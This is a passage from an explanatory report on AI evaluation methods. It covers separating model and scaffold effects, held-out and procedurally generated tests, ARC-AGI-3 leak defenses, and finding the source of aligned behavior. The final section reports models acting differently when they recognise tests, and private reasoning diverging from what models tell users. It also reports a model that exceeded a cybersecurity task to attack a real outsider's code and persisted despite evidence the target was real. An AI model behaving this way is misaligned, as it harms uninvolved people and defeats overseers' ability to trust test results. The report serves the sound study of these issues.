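Statisticians often handle such limits with odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), so 50% corresponds to odds of 1, 90% to 9, and 99% to 99. If we treat Astra's scores as probabilities, maximum effort raises the odds from 0.54 to 1.68 with the standard scaffold (a factor of 3.1) and from 29.3 to 70.4 with the provider's (a factor of 2.4). Measured this way, effort appears to help about equally with either scaffold.

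Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, turn these multiplications into additions:

standard scaffold: 0.52 − (−0.61) = 1.13

provider's scaffold: 4.25 − 3.38 ≈ 0.88

An interaction that is large in percentage points is almost zero in log-odds. Log-odds are a natural choice when a score is the chance of solving a task. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions the player uses, so here log-odds are just another way to transform the scale.

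The interaction's near-disappearance also depends on using maximum effort. If we use high effort instead, raising effort adds 0.80 to the log-odds with the standard scaffold and 3.53 with the provider's. The interaction returns, but effort now seems to help more with the better scaffold. Most of this reversal comes from the gap between 98.6% and 99.9%, each from a single run. Log-odds magnify small differences so much near 100% that we can't tell from these data whether there is an interaction.

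Some interactions remain however the scale is stretched or squeezed. If scaffold A scores higher than scaffold B with one model and lower with another, changing the scale in this way won't alter either result. Lewontin gives an example from fruit flies. Researchers had measured the survival of larvae from many genetic strains at three temperatures, and when survival is plotted against temperature, the strains' lines cross repeatedly. A strain that does better than another at 16.5°C may do worse at 25.5°C, so no single ranking of the strains is correct at every temperature.

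### Dividing up the variation

Biologists couldn't divide one plant's height between genes and environment, so they compared many plants. They asked what proportion of the variation in height goes with differences in genes and what proportion with differences in environment. This is called variance partition, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

Northcott illustrates it with invented heights, in centimeters, for three strains of corn and three fertilizers:

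| Fertilizer | Cheap strain | Normal strain | Expensive strain | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Green** | 75 | 80 | 85 | 80 |
| **FastGro** | 105 | 110 | 115 | 110 |
| **SuperGro** | 135 | 140 | 145 | 140 |
| **Average** | 105 | 110 | 115 | 110 |

To find the part that goes with the strain, we take each strain's average, subtract the overall average of 110, square the result and add up the squares. We then multiply by 3, because each average covers three plants. The fertilizers work the same way:

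strain: 3 × (5² + 0² + 5²) = 150

fertilizer: 3 × (30² + 0² + 30²) = 5,400

Fertilizer therefore accounts for 97% of the variation (5,400 out of 5,550). None of the variation comes from interaction, because each fertilizer adds the same height to every strain.

Now suppose the farmer can buy only three very similar fertilizers, which produce corn with average heights of 112, 110 and 108. The figure for fertilizer drops from 5,400 to 24, and the share for strain rises from 3% to 86%, even though the corn and its response to genes haven't changed.

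Lewontin calls the analysis "local" for this reason. It describes a particular population in a particular range of environments. His paper was partly a response to claims that highly heritable traits can't be changed much. A trait can be entirely heritable in today's population and still change completely when the environment does, as treatable inherited metabolic disorders show. Similarly, a low share for scaffolds among today's agents doesn't mean that a new scaffold can't help.

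Lewontin recommends studying the norm of reaction, a table of the outcome for every combination of genes and environment. The table of Astra's scores is a small norm of reaction. Lewontin accepts that partitioning variance can reveal how causes work if their effects add, as in the corn table, but he warns against assuming that they do. Interactions that are small within the range studied may become large outside it.

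### Model or scaffold?

Several research groups tried to separate the two in 2026, with results that seem to contradict each other. The most careful analysis of public leaderboards comes from Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, which treats agents the way educational researchers treat students taking an exam. The main data come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source software projects. An agent solves a task if its changes to the code pass the project's tests. Bulut assumed that

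log-odds of success = model + scaffold + pair − difficulty of the task

where "pair" is an adjustment for each combination of model and scaffold. The analysis covered 166 agents and 83,000 task results. It attributed 53% of the variation in ability to the model, 38% to the scaffold and 9% to the pair.

Bulut doesn't trust the 38%. Of the 111 models, 93 appeared in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds had run only one model. If a model and a scaffold have never been tested apart, a high score could be due to either, and how the credit is divided depends largely on the statistical method's starting assumptions. Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the 35 runs in which every model appeared in at least two scaffolds and every scaffold ran at least two models. The shares changed to 81% for the model, 14% for the scaffold and 5% for the pair.

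Those figures are rough because they come from only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The uncertainty intervals run from 54% to 93% for the model and from 2% to 39% for the scaffold. A second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, shows a similar pattern. Far more of its models had been tested in several scaffolds, and the corresponding shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

The share for the pair reflects interaction, chance, errors in the data, and unlabeled differences between agents. Two agents with the same labels may use different versions of a scaffold or have different numbers of attempts. Bulut found two agents whose files wrongly marked most or all of their tasks as failures. Including them would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

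Even a good statistical analysis of a leaderboard can't replace an experiment, because teams choose a model and a scaffold together and put different amounts of effort into tuning them. A scaffold may look good because the team behind it was good, so Bulut doesn't treat any of these effects as causal.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, used the same leaderboard to emphasize how much scaffolds matter. The model Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of almost 30 percentage points. The top thirty agents, by comparison, were all within 9 points of each other.

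A range of 30 points is compatible with a scaffold share of 14% because the agents in Bulut's data differ so much overall. They date from October 2023 to September 2026 and solve from 0.4% to 79.2% of the tasks. Much of that spread reflects three years of better models, and even a big scaffold effect is a small part of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the widest range. The median range among models with at least two scaffolds was about 16 points. Some of the variation within a model isn't due to the choice of scaffold, since three submissions with the same model and scaffold name solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

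Liu and colleagues also found interactions that no change of scale can remove. A scaffold from the company EPAM did better than the Agentless scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but worse with GPT-4o. Six of the nine interactions they tested were statistically significant. In Bulut's figures, Claude got its best result, 53%, with EPAM's scaffold, while GPT-4o solved 26% with that scaffold and 38% to 39% with two others. Bulut agrees that the pairing of model and scaffold matters but finds its overall effect small. Both findings can be right, because a few striking reversals may account for little of the variation across a whole leaderboard.

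Bulut's predictions of how models would score in scaffolds they hadn't been tested with give a sense of how much the scaffold matters in practice. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions were off by 7.4 points on average, compared with 7.2 when using the average of the same model's other scores. On Terminal-Bench, taking the scaffold into account reduced the error a little, from 4.9 points to 4.1.

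Experiments can avoid missing combinations by running every model in every scaffold. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, did this with three models and three scaffolds on 100 SWE-bench tasks. The simplest scaffold could not retry a failed step or check the model's work, while the fullest could do both, as well as summarize earlier steps and return to an earlier state.

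| Model | Minimal scaffold | Improved scaffold | Full scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **GLM-5.1** | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Applying the corn calculation to these nine scores gives 3% for the model, 88% for the scaffold and 9% for the interaction, almost the reverse of Bulut's result for Terminal-Bench. Zhang and colleagues chose models close together on a coding leaderboard and scaffolds ranging from bare to elaborate, which is like testing very different fertilizers on nearly identical strains of corn. They limit their claim to long tasks and models of similar strength, so Bulut's results don't refute it.

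Each of the three models scores highest in one of the scaffolds, which Zhang and colleagues count as further evidence of interaction. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because each score is an average of two runs. The half-point gap between GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 in the minimal scaffold is a difference of one successful attempt out of 200.

The best test so far of how results depend on the selection comes from medicine. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in five scaffolds on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records. It ran every combination three times to separate interaction from chance. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

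On the questions about long patient records, changing the scaffold produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model. When Wang and colleagues kept the same tasks and scaffolds but only three of the five models, the ratio rose to 1.45, so changing the scaffold now produced more variance than changing the model.

On the medical calculations and the record questions, scaffolds differed mostly in how often the agent delivered an answer. With one model, for example, one scaffold ran out of time in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. On questions that the agent answered in every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. A scaffold can therefore raise a score a lot without improving the model's medical reasoning, and a variance share would not show this.

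Other studies compare particular choices without calculating shares. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, changing the scaffold while keeping the model raised the score by 11.0 points. Changing the model while keeping the scaffold changed the score by 5.1 points in one comparison and 6.0 in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried three models in four scaffolds on customer service tasks. GPT-4o solved 6 of 15 tasks in its worst scaffold and 10 in its best, but with so few tasks and one attempt at each, some of that gap could easily be luck.

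These comparisons fit Northcott's definition, because they name both the change and the alternative. They don't show that scaffolds generally matter twice as much as models. If *DeltaScience* had replaced its model with one from 2023, the model would probably have looked far more important.

### Ranking models or ranking systems

Whether an interaction is useful information or noise depends on what someone wants to know. A hospital choosing an agent will use the model and scaffold together, so it benefits if they suit each other. But the same match misleads a researcher who wants to know which model is better, because the ranking might change in another scaffold.

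Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how much this matters, mainly on nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They used a reliability score from 0 to 1, where a high score means the ranking would change little in a new test of the same kind. Rankings of complete systems scored between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models.

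Adding more tasks hardly helps if the uncertainty comes from the scaffolds. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking would be

model variance ÷ (model variance + pair variance ÷ number of scaffolds)

If the two variances are equal, testing in one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5, even with a million tasks, and testing in four gives 0.8. On the nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would improve the model rankings by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, the score would rise from 0.148 to 0.153. These estimates are uncertain because each benchmark used only two or three scaffolds.

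Their results also depend on how they define a model. They count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models, because their main dataset does. By that rule, Astra's gain from extra effort would count toward the model. A tester who treats effort as one of the settings around the model would credit that gain to the scaffold.

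## Held-out and procedurally generated tests

Designers' knowledge of a test can raise a system's score, and even a complete account of what each part of the system adds can miss this. A team that knows the tasks in advance can write solutions into the scaffold, choose training data that covers the tasks, or tune settings until the score stops rising. Researchers try to limit this by keeping tests secret or by using procedural generation, in which a program creates new tasks by making random choices.

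### New to the system or new to its designers

In the 1960s, Thomas Evans wrote a program called ANALOGY that solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. The program had no training, so every puzzle was new to it. But Evans knew what such puzzles look like and had worked out how to solve them. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) mentions ANALOGY as a case in which the developer, not the program, solved the test.

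Chollet distinguishes system-centric generalization from developer-aware generalization. System-centric generalization means handling situations that are new to the system. Developer-aware generalization also requires that the situations be new to the system's developers.

An ordinary held-out test measures only system-centric generalization. Suppose an engineer trains a program to tell cats from dogs and sets aside 1,000 photos for the test. The program hasn't seen those photos, but the engineer knew it would need to recognize cats and dogs, and may have picked a network that suits photos of animals. The score therefore partly reflects the engineer's foresight. Chollet notes that the two kinds of generalization become the same if we count the developer as part of the system. Anything the developer anticipated then counts as familiar to the system, so only a situation new to both can show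 what the system works out without the developer's help.

A task used to test a language model has to be new to the model as well as to its developers. The model's training data may include a description of a puzzle from a web page that none of the developers ever looked at.

Chollet classifies generalization by how much new situations differ from old ones. Local generalization covers new examples of a familiar task, such as recognizing cats in new photos. Broad generalization covers unforeseen situations within a wide category, such as making coffee in any kitchen. Extreme generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

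### How to buy skill

Chollet argues that a high score at a known task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can produce skill by giving a system unlimited built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store every situation it has seen in a video game with a good move for each, then handle a new situation by copying the move from the most similar stored one. With enough stored examples it could play almost any game well, but its ability to generalize would never improve, since this depends only on how it measures similarity.

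Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after practicing for the equivalent of 45,000 years. It played a restricted version with 16 characters instead of over 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days how to beat it reliably.

Chollet also thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 worked much like the program with stored moves. GPT-5.6 Sol has since solved open problems in mathematics, so his view now looks wrong about what such systems can become. But his argument about buying skill doesn't depend on that view.

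To correct for bought skill, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes

skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over a chosen range of tasks, weighted by how much we value each one.

The last three quantities are measured against the shortest program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the fraction of that program's information that the system already has when it starts learning the task. Experience is the relevant new information that training provides, as a fraction of the same total. If a system has to see the same information several times before absorbing it, each exposure counts toward experience.

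Generalization difficulty is the fraction of the solution still missing when we know the system's starting state and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training. For example, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the correct label is "true". A program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearest one would succeed, since −0.1 is closer to 0.15. If the simplest training rule also passes the test, the generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the task's contribution, however high the system's skill.

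The following invented numbers show how the formula treats three systems that reach the same skill, which we can set to 1.

| System | Priors | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Fast learner** | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| **Slow learner** | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| **Mostly pre-programmed** | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

### Objections to the definition

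Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly because they rely on Kolmogorov complexity, and no method can find the length of the shortest program in every case. A compression program gives only an upper limit on that length. The measure of priors is a difference between two such lengths, so an estimate based on compression could be too high or too low. Chollet hoped for a "computable approximation" and acknowledged that the first ARC puzzles came without any measure of their generalization difficulty.

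Chollet concedes that priors are also hard to measure in practice. His solution is to compare only systems with similar priors and to list the priors that a test assumes, which is why the ARC puzzles and games rely on core knowledge. But a language model trained on trillions of words doesn't start with anything like a child's core knowledge, and psychologists don't agree on exactly what core knowledge contains.

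Chollet's "priors" are also broader than built-in knowledge. They include everything a system has when it starts a task, so a language model's priors for an unfamiliar game include all it learned in pretraining. The formula adds priors and experience together, so the boundary between them matters less, but someone would still have to measure the total.

Another limitation is that the answer depends on which tasks we value. Chollet accepts this and says that, for now, we can only meaningfully assess human-relevant tasks. He also accepts that skill is the right measure if we only want a system to perform a particular task. For example, a company that needs a chess program has no reason to care how efficiently the program learned.

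The definition is therefore more useful for designing tests than for scoring AI systems. Testers who can't measure priors and experience can still try to limit them by keeping the tasks secret and giving few examples of each.

### Overfitting to an evaluation

*Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) defined evaluation overfitting as doing well on a test without doing well across the conditions the test is supposed to represent. In Mountain Car, a standard test, a program learns to drive an underpowered car out of a valley. A designer who already knows the best way to drive the car could write it into the program, which would then beat every program that has to learn it.

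Whiteson and colleagues assumed that most such bias is unintentional. A designer with a simulator can try any number of settings and gradually learn what the test requires, so a better score may only mean that people know the test better.

One proposal is to test each program in many environments drawn at random from a stated range. In one helicopter exercise, for example, the wind differs in each trial. The designer may know the range but can't know which wind comes next, so the program has to adapt.

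Their experiment shows how this separates designers' knowledge from what a program learns. They randomly altered three standard exercises, including Mountain Car, by rescaling, shifting and distorting the measurements that the program receives. The program divides the range of each measurement into cells, so it needs to know how wide that range is. The researchers compared three versions:

- One used a fixed range wide enough for every altered exercise.
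- One found the range by itself as it went along.
- One, which they called the cheater, received the correct range for each exercise.

Whiteson and colleagues tuned all three versions on 25 altered exercises and tested them on 100 new ones. The adaptive version, which found the range by itself, clearly beat the fixed-range version and roughly matched the cheater. With a single unaltered exercise, a designer could have looked up the range and typed it in, so learning it would have seemed pointless. They admit that they set up the comparison to favor the adaptive version, because they wanted to show that varied tests can reveal this kind of learning at all.

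### How many levels an agent needs

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game built at OpenAI to measure generalization. The player starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without hitting any obstacles. A program generates each level from a number called a seed, so researchers can train an agent on exactly 100 levels, or 1,000, and test it on levels it has never seen.

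The table shows the percentage of levels that each of two convolutional networks solved after training. One network is small, with three layers, and the other is deeper.

| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **100** | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| **1,000** | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
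| **4,000** | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| **16,000** | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| **Unlimited** | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks solved nearly all of them but only two-thirds of new ones, so much of what they had learned applied only to the levels they had practiced. The deeper network needed about 4,000 training levels to bring the gap between practiced and new levels below 2 percentage points, and the small network about 16,000.

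The difference between architectures also showed up mainly on new levels. With 1,000 training levels, the networks' scores differed by only 2 points on the levels they had practiced, but by 12 points on new ones. With 100 training levels, the better architecture made no difference. Its advantage therefore depended on having enough data, and this kind of interaction makes it hard to divide credit between the architecture and the data.

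The number of levels needed also depends on the game. After training on 1,000 randomly generated mazes, the deeper network, with a memory added, solved 92% of those mazes but 68% of new ones. The gap was still over 5 points with 32,000 training mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

Cobbe and colleagues also tried several standard ways to discourage memorization, such as covering random parts of the picture during training. Each helped when the agent had only 500 levels to learn from. Combining three of them helped only slightly more than using one, possibly because they address the same weakness.

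The follow-up, Procgen, has 16 generated games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and started over whenever they failed, much as in the Atari games then used as tests. The agents became competent at the first several levels of most games. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to other levels.

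### Testing the learning method on hidden games

A Procgen agent faces new levels, but its designers know all 16 games. A 2020 competition came closer to testing developer-aware generalization by adding four games that entrants never saw. Teams had to submit training code rather than a trained agent, as Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*. The organizers ran this code on each game, including the hidden ones, and tested the resulting agents on 1,000 random levels.

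In the final round, the code could train on unlimited levels in one track and on only 200 levels of each game in the other. On a scale where 0 is roughly the worst possible score and 1 the best, the winning team scored 0.77 with unlimited levels and 0.61 with 200. The organizers' baseline scored 0.37 and 0.20. All ten finalists did worse with 200 levels, and the limit changed their ranking. The team that came second with unlimited levels came eighth with 200.

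The runner-up in the 200-level track scored 0.53 using the same basic algorithm as the baseline, improving the result mainly by tuning the settings and penalizing large weights. This shows how much designers can contribute without changing the learning method. The final score doesn't separately measure how well their choices worked on unfamiliar games, because it averaged 20 games, 16 of which were public.

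### The limits of generated tasks

Fresh levels prevent an agent from succeeding by remembering old ones. Generating tests also lets researchers control exactly what a model has practiced, as in experiments with generated word problems. But all the levels of a generated game come from the same program, so they have a lot in common.

A CoinRun level contains little that is new to someone who has the game's level generator. The generator accepts 2³² seeds (over 4 billion), and the seed determines everything about the level, so 32 bits are enough to specify any level completely. The rest of what a player sees follows from a program that the developers can read.

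Chollet makes two objections to tests like CoinRun. They measure only local generalization, since every level is another example of the same game. Developers can also use the generator to produce unlimited training data, which is one of the ways to buy skill. After an agent has practiced on 2 million levels, as the one with unlimited levels did, little in the test is new to it. People made most of the original ARC puzzles by hand because Chollet worried that if one program produced them all, developers could work out how it operates and solve every puzzle at once.

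Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish overfitting from fitting, which means suiting the conditions one cares about. If a warehouse robot will only face randomly stacked boxes, randomly generated stacks are a fair test and sensible training data. The result is misleading if someone treats it as evidence about other conditions.

A test with procedurally generated levels can also fail to show what an agent has learned. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right end of the level, so an agent could get a perfect score by looking for the coin or just by running to the right. Other researchers later moved the coin to test which behavior agents had learned.

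Language models can now write exam questions too, and these questions have regularities of their own. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes FLAME, a system that writes new questions about subjects such as machine learning and corporate finance. To check whether models had memorized any questions, its developers hid part of each one, such as an answer option, and asked the models to fill it in. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 supplied the hidden part much less often for FLAME's questions than for those in older benchmarks.

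That is good evidence that the models had not memorized FLAME's questions. But the models may still have read the textbooks the questions are based on, so a correct answer could come from recalling the subject matter. The models also sometimes guessed the hidden part of a question that had never been published. FLAME's developers suspect that some questions follow a pattern that makes the next option predictable. A model trained on many such questions might learn the pattern without learning the finance.

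Chollet suggests ways to make generated tests less predictable. Testers could give a program built for one game secret variants with different rules, and score it on how much practice it needs on each. Alternatively, a "teacher" program could keep inventing tasks that are new and challenging for the system being tested. Chollet adds that the teacher would need to draw on an outside source, such as the real world, or its tasks would eventually stop being new.

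### How ARC-AGI-3 tries to stay new

Instead of using a generator, ARC Prize set up a small game studio whose developers designed each ARC-AGI-3 game by hand. They made the private games unlike the public ones, and made many more private games than public ones. *ARC-AGI-3* contrasts this with ARC-AGI-2, which had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The public games are meant to show people the format, not to serve as training material.

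The studio also ran automated checks against lucky wins. Under its standard, random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, although first levels could be easier. In one game, random play wins the first level about once in 355 attempts.

The studio also compared games with each other, asking whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as their separate solutions combined. *ARC-AGI-3* calls such games "likely insufficiently distinct". This check resembles Chollet's measure of how much a solution to one task helps with another, but it uses programs that people can actually write.

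This check is quite lenient. Suppose each of two games takes 400 lines of code to solve. The separate solutions total 800 lines, so the pair fails only if a program of 400 lines or fewer solves both, which means the second game requires essentially nothing beyond what solves the first. If the games share three-quarters of their code, the joint program needs 300 shared lines and 100 more for each game, or 500 in total, and the pair passes.

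Checking games in pairs can also miss what the whole collection has in common. If the solutions to all 135 games shared the same 300 lines and each added 100 of its own, every pair would pass, yet one program of 13,800 lines would solve all the games, compared with 54,000 lines for separate solutions. The real games may have much less in common, but passing the check shows only that no two are near-duplicates. Developers who find the common part could still build it into a scaffold.

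*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes task-specific overfitting, which uses knowledge of particular games, from domain-specific overfitting, which prepares for this type of game in general, for instance by training on look-alikes. Keeping the games secret is a good defense against the first but does much less to prevent the second. Developers had known since the launch that the games use colored grids, withhold their goals, and have levels that build on earlier ones, so they had about six months to use that information before GPT-6 Astra reached its high scores in September 2026.

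Keeping custom scaffolds off the official leaderboard is one defense against such preparation. ARC Prize also requires commercial providers to earn over $10 million a month from their models, on the theory that a company with many customers can't specialize in one benchmark. The rule may discourage narrow models, but a large company can easily train a general model and still give it extra practice on puzzle games.

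A new version of a benchmark is a kind of held-out test. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 68.8% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when it came out. They found that systems of every type did much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign that AI struggles to combine several rules.

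Some of the drop may instead have occurred because preparation for the earlier benchmark no longer helped. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the winning entries of the 2025 competition used hundreds of thousands of synthetic examples. The versions also differ in difficulty, since a typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and 300 seconds in ARC-AGI-2. The third version also changed the format and scoring, so we can't tell from the size of the drop how much of the earlier score came from preparation.

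### When nobody knows which set is harder

Comparing public and private scores should help reveal preparation, because developers can practice on the public games. But the comparison requires knowing which set is harder, and ARC Prize has contradicted itself on that. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the public games easier, while the current testing policy, which ARC Prize wrote or updated after testing Astra, calls them harder.

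With the official setup, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the public games are easier, we would expect this gap from a model with no special preparation. If they are harder, the gap suggests that Sol had benefited from seeing those games or similar ones.

Both documents may have been right when written. The paper describes what the designers intended, while the policy may reflect how systems have performed. ARC Prize could settle this by publishing the proportion of human players who finished the games in each set, since the players had not seen either set before.

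The policy's rule for confirming outside submissions accepts a new score if the public and semi-private results are within 15 points of each other, regardless of which is higher. Sol's results would pass under either description, so the rule doesn't resolve the problem.

The disagreement also affects how ARC Prize watches for leaks. Its policy is to treat a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This makes sense for ARC-AGI-1, where public scores are normally higher. But if the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games are easier than the public ones, a leak would raise the higher score and widen the gap. The gap also narrows without a leak as models improve, because both scores approach 100%.

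### Leaks through repeated testing

Each use of a secret test can leak its questions, most simply when a company's servers keep them. ARC Prize requires providers to agree not to retain the semi-private games. It also keeps web search off so that a model can't reveal a game by looking for help online. Outsiders have to trust that these measures work. The fully private set is much less likely to leak because ARC Prize restricts access to a few trusted parties.

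Information can also leak through the scores, even if nobody sees the questions, because choosing the best of many versions favors lucky ones. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally good versions of a system on 55 games, and each version has an even chance of winning each game. The best score will be about 63% on average, so a developer who reports it will typically be reporting about 13 points of luck.

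Procedural generation is a good remedy for this because the developer can test the winner on new levels from the same generator, where its score will probably fall back to about 50%. A fixed set of 55 games provides nothing new to test it on.

The Procgen competition, which evaluated 4,805 submissions, gave teams many chances to learn from their scores. One hidden game counted for half the score in the first round and was among the four hidden games in the second, so teams could in principle adapt to it without seeing it. The final score was also the best of three trials, which favors systems whose results vary a lot.

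ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are "not a development tool" and that they shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. Publishing only one run per setting also limits what anyone can learn from the scores, but it makes a real improvement harder to tell from luck.

Whiteson and colleagues foresaw this difficulty. They thought secret tests work well in a competition, where everyone is tested at about the same time, but that a test probably can't be kept secret long enough to compare systems over many years. An open generator can be used indefinitely, but designers can adapt to it. ARC Prize's solution is to release a new version of ARC-AGI about once a year. This replaces tasks that may have leaked, but scores on different versions can't be compared directly.

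## Finding the source of aligned behavior

Researchers can also use comparisons to find out why an AI system behaves well. Aligned behavior is conduct that fits what the designers and users intend, such as being honest, refusing harmful requests and keeping to limits. Its source is often harder to identify than the source of a capability, because good conduct may consist of not doing something. A system must have got the solution to a hard puzzle from somewhere, but it may leave a file alone simply because it had no reason to open it.

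Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent to check last month's invoices and stay out of the payroll folder. The agent finishes the job without ever getting into the folder. There are at least six possible explanations:

| Explanation | What happened | Comparison that would single it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Outside filter** | The agent tried to open the folder, and separate software stopped it | Record what the agent attempts with the filter on and off |
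| **System prompt** | The agent followed the firm's instruction | Delete the instruction and change nothing else |
| **Post-training** | The developers had rewarded the model for staying within its task | Run saved versions of the model from before and after that training |
| **Text about AI in pretraining** | The model had learned from articles and stories how AI assistants act | Pretrain two models on text that differs only in how it portrays AI, then give both the same post-training |
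| **No opportunity** | The folder was locked, or nothing in the job made it useful | Check that a simple script can open the folder, and give the agent a reason to look |
| **Test awareness** | The agent noticed that the firm was fictional and avoided anything suspicious | Present the same job in a form the agent can't tell from ordinary work |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and one can hide another, as overlapping parts do in an ablation. For example, if training alone would keep the agent out of the folder, deleting the instruction won't change its behavior.

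Asking a model why it behaved well is not a reliable way to find the source of the behavior. The UK's AI Security Institute compared models' private reasoning with what they presented to users. In tests where a model continued sabotage already under way, the two did not match in 65% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 5% to 8% for two earlier Claude models.

### A small factorial design

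Testers can combine four of the comparisons in one experiment with 16 conditions: filter on or off, prompt on or off, earlier or later checkpoint (a saved version of the model), and test-like or ordinary setting. The invented figures below show the percentage of harmful requests for which the user gets harmful help.

| | Ordinary, no filter | Test-like, no filter | Ordinary, filter | Test-like, filter |
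| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Earlier checkpoint, no prompt** | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| **Earlier checkpoint, prompt** | 60 | 60 | 6 | 6 |
| **Later checkpoint, no prompt** | 30 | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| **Later checkpoint, prompt** | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 |

The earlier checkpoint should already follow instructions but have had no safety training. A base model may fail to help with any request, harmful or not, and its failures would look like refusals.

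A company that tests only its finished product, in a setting the model can recognize as a test, will report the 0.4% in the bottom right corner. The rest of the table shows where that figure comes from. Without a prompt or filter, safety training lowers the rate by 50 points in ordinary settings and by 70 in test-like ones, so 20 of those 70 points appear only when the model can recognize a test. With the filter on, the same training seems to lower the rate by only 5 points in ordinary settings, because the filter leaves little for it to prevent. The unfiltered columns are therefore the ones to use for learning about the model.

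Testers can fill all 16 cells for a chatbot with only eight sets of runs, because they can save each answer and check later whether the filter would have blocked the request or the answer. They need to run an agent separately with the filter on and off, since a blocked action changes what the agent does next.

The design does not vary two of the possible explanations, opportunity and pretraining text. Every condition has to give the model an opportunity to show the behavior being measured, because otherwise a rate of zero would be uninformative. Varying the pretraining text requires training new models, which is so expensive that few researchers have tried it.

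### Filters, obstacles and instructions

During a UK AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and tried to get harmful code into the software project of a real, uninvolved person. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had disabled the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its general-release models, so the runs are evidence about the model itself and don't show how often a product with those safeguards would do the same.

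Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) followed up with 100 simulated scenarios in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They ran eight models, again with filters off, and measured how often each tried a similar attack on an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored 0%, but apparently for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, its reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, so it might attack in an environment where doing so is easier.

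Järviniemi and colleagues also took Mythos 5's compacted summary of its work just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. Even with all 16, the model continued attacking in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

The weights and the situation were the same in both conditions, so the instruction caused the model's restraint in the other 22 samples. This is reassuring for a firm that includes the instruction, but the model did not hold back when given only the facts.

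### Changing what a model reads about AI

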